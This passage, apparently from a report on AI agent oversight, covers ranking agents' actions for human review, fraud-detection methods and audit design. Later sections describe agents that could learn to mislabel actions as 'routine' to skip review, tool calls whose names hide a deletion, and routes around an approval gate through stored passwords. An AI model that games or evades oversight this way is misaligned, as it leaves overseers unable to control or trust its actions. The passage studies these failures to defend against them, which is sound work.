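| Rank by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |
| CASEL without sandbox or approval | 15.53% | 0.194 | 0% |

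With no checks at all, 32.76 per cent of trajectories were harmful.

CASEL prevented no more harm than multiplying probability by consequence, but it sent people only about 10,400 actions per run instead of 15,100. When the team also equalised the burden of interruptions, the simple product still had slightly fewer harmful trajectories, at 6.22 per cent, but its average harm, at 0.126, was slightly higher than CASEL's. A firm could reasonably start with the simple product and add the rest of CASEL if its reviewers are overloaded.

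Ranking decisions by consequence alone resulted in the fewest harmful trajectories, but in more harm on average than ranking them by the probability of a mistake times its consequence. Ranking by consequence alone uses checks on serious actions that are almost certainly right, and it misses mistakes that are more likely but have moderate consequences.

Limiting CASEL to automated verification increased harm the most, more than doubling the share of harmful trajectories. When a change is reversible, a trial run can be a better use of resources than a closer review, much as copying the table is better than reviewing decision C.

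The risk budget increased harm by leaving less computation for dangerous actions. Once the estimated risks of the actions that had run directly added up to a trajectory's limit, CASEL had to check even low-risk actions near the end, with the same total computation. The true risk was also higher than the estimate for 54 per cent of the actions that ran directly, so the budget could not guarantee its limit. Chen's deliberately high reserves are better suited to a guarantee.

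The main test did not use clarification, so Zhang and colleagues ran another in which 10 per cent of actions lacked information about what the user wanted. Asking the user reduced the share of harmful trajectories from 19.1 to 8.4 per cent. Without that option, CASEL reduced it only to 18.5 per cent with the same amount of computing, because verification and sandboxes can't reveal what the user meant. None of the tests used the sixth response, abstaining.

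The tests used no real agents or human reviewers. Consequences were on the 0 to 1 scale, not in dollars, and the team assumed how well each response would work. It assumed that approval would stop 96 per cent of errors, far above the catch rates of 30 and 60 per cent for decisions C and D. When the team halved the effectiveness of every response, CASEL's lead over uncertainty ranking fell from nearly eight percentage points to about three, with 21.0 per cent of trajectories harmful under CASEL and 24.3 per cent under uncertainty ranking.

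### Errors that a reviewer can fix

Finding a mistake is useful only if the reviewer can do something about it. Park and colleagues tested this idea on AI systems' answers, not their actions. They multiplied the chance that an answer was wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divided by the cost of the review. In the main test, every review had the same cost.

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. The review budget covered 20 per cent of the answers, or 144. Since 360 answers were wrong, any ranking would leave at least 60 per cent of the wrong ones unreviewed.

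| Ranking | Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | Share of wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

Almost all of the 144 answers that each ranking selected for review were wrong, so neither ranking could have found many more errors. But only about 43 of the answers selected by risk were correctable, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. A reviewer can replace a wrong number with the right one from the table, but an answer that goes beyond what a study found is harder to correct because the evidence may not point to a single right wording.

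In the run that Park and colleagues break down by error type, the review-value ranking left only 6.7 per cent of the number errors unreviewed, but it never selected an overstretched finding for review. When the researchers weighted all the wrong answers by their assumed impact, this ranking left 66.8 per cent of the weighted total unreviewed, compared with 54.9 per cent for the risk ranking.

The researchers decided in advance which types of error were easy to correct and which counted as corrected after a review. Both choices favour the same types of error, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on them. In one check, when the assumed ease of correction was raised for every type, the review-value ranking scored 0.888, slightly worse than the 0.881 for ranking by risk alone.

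A reviewer who suspects fraud in decision B can stop the payment without knowing the right account number, but rejecting an answer in the test earns no credit unless the reviewer also corrects it. For an approval gate, the catch rate is therefore a better factor than ease of correction.

### What fraud teams already do

Banks had to decide which card payments to stop long before AI agents existed. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example in which the costs depend on the size of the payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, while approving a genuine one earns 2 per cent. With these values, the bank should sometimes refuse a large payment even though it is probably genuine. It should refuse a $5,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 2.3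 per cent, but a $100 payment only if the chance is above about 15 per cent.

*Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning for detecting transfer fraud* extends this to bank transfers, with a separate threshold for each transfer. *FraudFox* (2026) adds that orders should not be chosen for investigation by multiplying their price by their chance of fraud, because this leaves out the cost of investigating and the annoyance to honest customers. For example, a $2,000 order with a 1 per cent chance of fraud and a $40 order with a 50 per cent chance both have an expected loss of $20. If investigating an honest customer costs $15 in goodwill, the expected goodwill cost is $14.85 for the large order and $7.50 for the small one, so the small order is the better one to investigate.

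A threshold can still flag more cases than a team can handle. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, trained a model to rank the most profitable cases first, allowing for uncertainty about how many the team would reach. They compared it on 14 datasets from fraud detection, lending and marketing with models that estimate each case separately. The average score for expected profit was 0.36 for the ranking model, 0.29 for a model that took costs into account but not capacity, and 0.21 for one that ignored both. Cases in an approval queue arrive over time and take different amounts of work, and the paper left both complications for later research.

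Reviewers also differ in which errors they catch. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) estimate each analyst's chance of being right about each case, then assign the whole batch without exceeding anyone's workload. In tests on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. In the invented queue, a database engineer who caught 80 per cent of wrong deletions would raise C's avoided loss from $234 to $624, or $31.20 a minute, which would move C ahead of A.

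Matching cases to analysts well can make a skilled analyst's record look worse, because the hardest cases go to that analyst. Alves and colleagues suggest assigning some cases at random so that a firm can compare its analysts fairly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies their treatment of cost and workload to the approval of AI agents' actions and also accounts for reviewers getting tired.

### Small customers at the back of the queue

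If two refunds are equally likely to be wrong and take equally long to review, a dollar ranking always puts the larger one first. Reviewing a $40 refund that otherwise resembles A avoids only $1.80 of loss per minute, so nobody would look at it if the queue never emptied.

Small decisions don't always come last, since a quick check of refund A ranks above a slow check of the $150,000 deletion risk. But the objection is right about similar cases, and $40 may matter more to one customer than $4,000 does to another. A firm can correct small mistakes when people complain, but customers who don't notice a mistake or don't have time to argue lose the money.

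Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, measured the trade-off on real online card payments. Ranking payments by fraud score and reviewing the top 1 per cent caught 18.8 per cent of the fraudulent dollars. Multiplying the score by the amount raised this to 38.4 per cent, but the fraudulent share of the flagged dollars fell from 89 to 33 per cent. The dollar ranking also flagged many more of large customers' genuine payments.

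A compromise is to multiply by the square root of the amount, so that a $10,000 payment counts ten times as much as a $100 one instead of 100 times. In Wu's test, this still caught 33.5 per cent of the fraudulent dollars and ranked fraud above genuine payments more reliably than multiplying by the full amount did. It reduces the disadvantage for small customers but does not guarantee any of them a review.

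Minimum coverage guarantees that some small decisions are reviewed. A firm might reserve 48 minutes of an eight-hour day for refunds under $50. If reviewing these refunds avoids $1.80 of loss per minute, and reviewing other decisions would avoid $18, the policy costs the firm about $780 a day. Managers can then decide whether treating customers with small claims better is worth that amount. The reserved time is more useful if reviewers look for shared causes. Finding one wrong rule behind 500 refused refunds of $40 would help customers who are owed $20,000 in total.

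Random checks give every decision some chance of review and provide data on errors. If a firm checks 2 per cent of 5,000 small refunds, or 100, and one in ten refunds is wrong, it can expect to find about ten errors, enough to reveal a serious problem. Each refund still has a 98 per cent chance of going unreviewed, so random checks are better for finding patterns than for protecting individual customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping some decisions for people, partly so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses random audits to decide which fraud cases software may handle alone and leaves the rest to analysts.

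Mandatory categories send certain decisions to a person whatever their dollar value. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes irreversible, unfamiliar and high-impact actions in these categories. A firm could add closing a customer's account or refusing a hardship payment, where the dollar amount is a poor measure of the harm. But mandatory reviews use the same limited time as other reviews. If a person had to check every deletion, C would take up the whole 20 minutes, and the firm would avoid $234 of loss instead of $816. A firm that adds such a rule should also add reviewer time to carry it out.

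## Checking the figures against outcomes and guarding against manipulation

A firm has to estimate a decision's probability of error and loss before it knows the outcome. It later learns what some decisions cost, and it can correct its estimates if it recorded each one.

### Comparing predictions with results

This invented table compares a year of predictions with what happened after an agent's actions took effect.

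| Group | Decisions | Errors: predicted / actual | Cost per error: predicted / actual | Total loss: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5,000 | 200 / 400 | $400 / $200 | $80,000 / $80,000 |
| Payments to changed bank details | 200 | 4 / 3 | $36,000 / $40,000 | $144,000 / $120,000 |
| Table deletions | 100 | 4 / 6 | $19,500 / $5,000 | $78,000 / $30,000 |

The agent made twice as many refund errors as predicted, but each cost $200 instead of the predicted $400, so the total loss matched the prediction of $80,000. If the cost per error later rises to $400, the firm will lose $160,000 while still predicting $80,000. The firm should therefore check the probability of an error and the loss per error separately.

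The deletions cost less than half the predicted $19,500 because all six restores worked. That doesn't show that the estimate was too high. If one restore in ten fails, all six will still work 53 per cent of the time.

Totals are an even weaker test when losses are rare and large. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $1 million, but the chance of no loss is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. That chance would be 72 per cent if the true probability were a third of the estimate, and 5 per cent if it were three times the estimate. A year without a loss is therefore weak evidence of which probability is right. By contrast, the earlier queue of 1,000 independent refunds would almost certainly lose between $30,000 and $50,000, so a total of $60,000 would be strong evidence of a bad estimate.

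Near misses provide much more data on rare losses. A near miss is a wrong decision that did little harm because a reviewer stopped it or someone repaired it in time. Suppose the 0.01 per cent combines a 1 per cent chance that the decision is wrong with a 1 per cent chance that the repair then fails. Among 10,000 decisions, the firm should find about 100 errors, nearly all of them near misses. If it finds 300, it knows that its estimate of the probability of error was too low, and it may learn this before it loses $1 million.

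The firm can test the other 1 per cent by rehearsing the repair, though by the 3/*n* rule it would need about 300 rehearsals without a failure. A rehearsal can also be easier than a real repair. For example, restoring a table from a healthy backup does not test what happens when the agent's command deletes the backup too, as happened at PocketOS.

The record should include what each repair cost, such as staff hours, bank fees and credits to annoyed customers, because otherwise a successful repair looks free. The firm should also give errors time to surface. Prove AI, the vendor of auditing tools, warns that accounting mismatches can take a long and irregular time to discover, so a low count of early corrections is weak evidence that the decisions were right.

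### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a reviewer rejects decision B, the $60,000 payment to changed bank details, the firm may never learn whether the account belonged to a thief. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this kind of gap and used bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, and judges don't choose whom to release at random.

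In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem while advising a small-loans company. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. He could test a model stricter than the officers by checking whether the extra people it refused had defaulted, but he could not test a more lenient one, because the extra people it approved had never received a loan.

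An approval gate can also leave errors undetected. A firm may not notice that it refunded the wrong customer, whereas a lender usually notices when a borrower stops paying. If the firm reviews only decisions with high exposure figures, it finds errors only among those. Decisions with low figures then seem even safer, and the firm may lower its estimates for them further.

Statistical corrections can fill some of these gaps. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates if the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing and every kind of case had some chance of being observed. Both assumptions can fail at a gate. A reviewer may reject a payment because the supplier sounded nervous on the phone and not record it, and a firm that rejects every payment to a certain country has no outcomes for that country. De-Arteaga,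 Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often don't work even when the records contain everything that mattered.

Without such assumptions, a firm can still calculate limits on the number of errors. Suppose reviewers rejected 60 of 1,000 payments, and a proposed new rule would have approved 25 of those 60. Anywhere from 0 to 25 of those approvals would have been errors. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial of two ways of working, such as reviewers with and without AI advice, can narrow this range, because the firm sees some outcomes in each group that it would not have seen in the other.

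*The Selective Labels Problem* also uses differences in leniency between people, through a method called contraction. Suppose a firm assigns payments to reviewers at random, and one approves 95 per cent while another approves 85 per cent. An analyst can take the lenient reviewer's approvals, use the software's ranking to remove the riskiest until 85 per cent of the payments assigned to that reviewer remain, and compare the error rate among those with the strict reviewer's. This works only if errors in approved payments are eventually discovered, and it cannot assess the payments that the lenient reviewer rejected.

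### Random checks

The most direct remedy for hidden errors is to review a random sample of low-ranked decisions. Suppose reviewers check the 500 highest-ranked payments in a batch of 10,000 and find 30 errors. They also check 190 of the other 9,500, chosen at random, and find two errors. Because they checked 2 per cent of the lower-ranked payments, each error found there represents about 50. The estimate is therefore 100 errors in the low-ranked group and 130 overall, an error rate of 1.3 per cent. Dividing the 32 errors found by the 690 payments checked would give 4.6 per cent.

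Two errors are not much to go on, though. They are consistent with anything from about 12 to 360 errors in the low-ranked group.

Tax authorities face the same trade-off between finding errors and measuring them. America's Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 random returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect unpaid tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year to audit.

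| How the software chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate of underpayment | Spread of that error between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points |
| 10% at random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points |
| 10% at random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4 points |
| Random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points |
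| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random greatly improved the estimate, and the drop in tax found was small enough to be due to chance. An estimate from the random part alone is unbiased, but with only 60 returns a year, it could be far off. In the fourth method, every return had some chance of selection, and the researchers used that chance to weight each result, as in the payment example. A firm could do the same by giving decisions with larger exposure figures a higher chance of review and recording the chance used.

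Random checks also burden people who did nothing wrong. Entirely random audits turned up less than $200 in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent when the software picked the cases with the highest predicted amounts. A random check at a gate can similarly delay an honest customer's refund.

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use random checks to adjust the review threshold automatically. People review every decision where the software's confidence falls below the threshold, plus a random share of the rest. An error found by a random check raises the threshold, so that people review more. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the firm will tolerate 10 per cent of errors going unreviewed and checks 5 per cent of high-confidence decisions, an error found by a random check moves the threshold 170 times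 as far as one found below the threshold. This is because each error found by a random check represents 20 errors, most of which went unreviewed.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ) ÷ *n* on average, where γ is the share of random checks, η sets how fast the threshold moves, and *n* is the expected number of errors. With both settings at 0.05, the gap is at most four percentage points after 1,000 errors, but after 40 errors there is no useful limit. The method is therefore better suited to refunds than to rare payment fraud. It also counts a $40 error the same as a $40,000 one and assumes that reviewers are always right. The team tested it on screening harmful requests, annotating text and labelling data, but not on payments.

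### Second reviews, dry runs and replays

A second review can help estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose two people independently check the same 200 payments. The first finds eight errors and the second finds ten, including four of the first reviewer's eight. The first reviewer therefore caught four of the ten errors the second found, which suggests that the first reviewer catches 40 per cent of errors and that there are 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 in total. Together they found 14, so about six remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, such as well-forged invoices, or if the second can see the first one's verdict.

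A second reviewer can also estimate what a rejected decision would have cost, but this is an opinion rather than a recorded outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in neurology, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. The researchers evaluate these cases separately, using experts' guesses, which they call imperfect. A firm should likewise keep reviewers' guesses separate from recorded losses. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling gaps with experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. This would save effort at a gate but could also build a shared mistake into the data.

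A dry run calculates what an action would change without carrying out the action. If an agent says it will delete 40 old rows and the dry run lists 40,000, the reviewer has a much better idea of the possible loss. But a dry run shows only the direct effect on the system, not whether a customer will leave as a result. Similarly, a trial payment to a new account doesn't prove who owns the account.

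Replaying logs lets a firm test new rules on old proposals. Chen designed the Actuarial Action Interface so that the same proposals, records and rules always give the same result, down to the last byte. The software can't read the clock or ask a language model to repair an unclear request, and it draws the same random numbers each time. Any difference in a replay under new rules must therefore come from the rules. Chen had tested whether the main components give repeatable results, but had not yet tested a full replay.

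A replay can't show how people or agents would have responded to the new rules. An agent whose action was refused might have tried something else, as the models in Chen's live database test did. Chen's replay of published customer-service logs could not show what would have happened after the software referred an action to a person. D'Amour notes that human decisions can't be rerun either, since nobody can observe how a loan officer would have judged the same application without the AI's advice. A replay also reuses the firm's loss estimates, so it can't reveal errors in them.

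### How wrong a figure can be

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs within plausible limits to see how the result changes. If decision B's probability of error is between 1 and 4 per cent and its loss if wrong is between $18,000 and $72,000, its expected loss could be anywhere from $180 to $2,880. But both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If their errors are unrelated, a narrower range of about $270 to $1,900 has roughly the same chance of containing the true expected loss as each input's range has of containing that input's true value.

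The firm should then ask whether any plausible change in the figures would alter what it does. If every figure in a queue is three times too high, the order of review stays the same, but some reviews may not be worth doing. Suppose a two-minute check of a $400 refund costs $2 and seems to avoid $3.60 of loss. If the true saving is a third of that, $1.20, the firm loses 80 cents on each check.

Errors that differ between decisions can also change the order, but sometimes only if they are large. In the invented queue, the best use of a reviewer's 20 minutes was to check the email (D) and the payment (B), which avoided $816. This is still the best choice if the estimated avoided loss for any one of the four decisions is three times too high or too low. But if the estimate for B is three times too high and the estimate for the deletion (C) is three times too low, reviewing C would avoid $702,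 while reviewing D and B would avoid only $432. Finding out more about B and C is therefore more useful than refining the estimate for the refund.

Xu and colleagues removed the ratings in their risk score one at a time to see which mattered most. Removing the rating for irreversibility lowered the score's rank correlation from 0.948 to 0.751, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the ratings for uncertainty or the number of records affected made less difference. This is a reason to check first whether an action really can be undone, although the result comes from one scoring system.

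### Who gains from a wrong figure

An agent's own description of its action is a poor basis for the dollar estimate. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and actions labelled "routine" go through faster, training could make it use that label more often, whether or not the label is accurate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards. An outsider can also supply the description, for example by labelling an invoice a low-risk renewal.

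Teams have reasons to lower estimates as well. Suppose managers judge a refund team by how quickly it pays. A review of a $400 refund breaks even at a 0.56 per cent chance of error, so if the team enters 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, every such refund skips review. A risk department may have reason to raise estimates, since managers will blame it for a large loss but probably not for a thousand small delays. Few studies have examined how often people skew estimates for agents in either direction. A firm can limit both problems by having someone outside the two departments set the estimates, and by comparing each department's past estimates with the results of random checks.

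A vendor or insurer may report a figure that is correct for its own purposes but too low for the firm's. Suppose a mistake on B always costs $36,000, the agent's vendor limits its liability to $1,000, and the firm's insurance has a $10,000 deductible. The expected loss is $20 for the vendor, $520 for the insurer and $720 in total. A gate that used the vendor's $20 would approve the payment, so the firm should ask which losses any outside figure includes. An insurer may also prefer a high estimate when it sets the premium.

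Reviewers' incentives affect the evidence they collect. In Agarwal and colleagues' theoretical model, one AI system solves tasks and another decides which answers to audit. Suppose the auditor earns 100 points for catching an error, loses 5 points for each audit and loses another 20 if the answer was right. Auditing then gains points on average only while fewer than 79 per cent of answers are right. As the solver improves, the auditor has less incentive to check, and errors can return unnoticed.

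A firm that rewards reviewers only for catching errors could create the same problem. Random checks of low-ranked decisions need skilled people and usually find nothing, so Prove AI expects them to be hard to defend when budgets are tight. It cites a KPMG survey of about a thousand senior finance leaders in which only 29 per cent said they formally track where AI adoption fails. The firm could set a fixed number of random checks and pay reviewers for doing them, whether or not they find errors.

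### Calculating the figure outside the agent

The safest arrangement is for software separate from the agent to calculate the figure from facts it can verify, namely the arguments of the agent's tool call and what the software itself looks up in the firm's records. The reviewer can see the agent's explanation, but that explanation should not be able to lower the figure.

The software also has to check what a call does, because the call's name can mislead. In one of Chen's tests, a call named "archive account" carried a setting that would permanently delete the account. The software classified the call by its effect and required the full reserve of 1,000 units. Another call used a general-purpose database tool to send a command that deleted a table. An early version of the rules classified this call as an ordinary outside commitment and required only 230 units, which fit within the budget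 of 500, so the deletion went ahead. Under Chen's revised rules, the software reads the command inside the call first and requires 1,000 units. These rules cover the commands used in the test but not every command a database accepts.

Rules need version numbers, since a small edit can change thousands of figures. In Chen's design, changing the version cancels any permission issued under the old rules. A firm should also store each figure and its inputs in a log that allows additions but no edits, so that it can later compare the figure with the result. Before adopting a new version, it can replay last quarter's decisions and list those that would no longer get a review. Someone who doesn't benefit from faster approvals should approve the list.

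Verified fields can still mislead. A thief who changed a supplier's bank details three months ago will get past a rule that flags only changes made in the past month. Fixed rules are also predictable, so anyone who learns that payments below a certain exposure figure skip review can keep theirs below it. Random checks help because nobody can predict which payments they will cover. The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues holds even when someone adapts to the results of earlier audits, but it is still weak if errors are rare.

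### Actions that never reach the gate

An exposure figure covers only actions that pass through the approval gate. Chen excludes stolen logins, attacks on the software that carries out approved actions, and hidden routes around the interface. If an agent can run commands on a computer that stores a password for the payment system, it may be able to pay a supplier without creating a pending decision. The gate's records would then show a low total exposure while money left the account.

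An agent can cause some harm without proposing a change that the gate can price. Chen's interface tracks data reads in a separate budget, and Chen leaves pricing the loss of privacy to later work. An agent can also give bad advice that a person follows, or fail to propose a payment on time, so that the supplier charges a late fee.

A firm can look for missing actions by comparing the gate's log with outside records. If the bank statement lists 1,000 payments from the agent's account and the log has only 988, someone should trace the other 12. The same comparison works for database changes and sent emails if those systems keep logs the agent can't edit. It won't reveal a promise made in a chat that nobody saved, or an invoice that the agent never proposed to pay.
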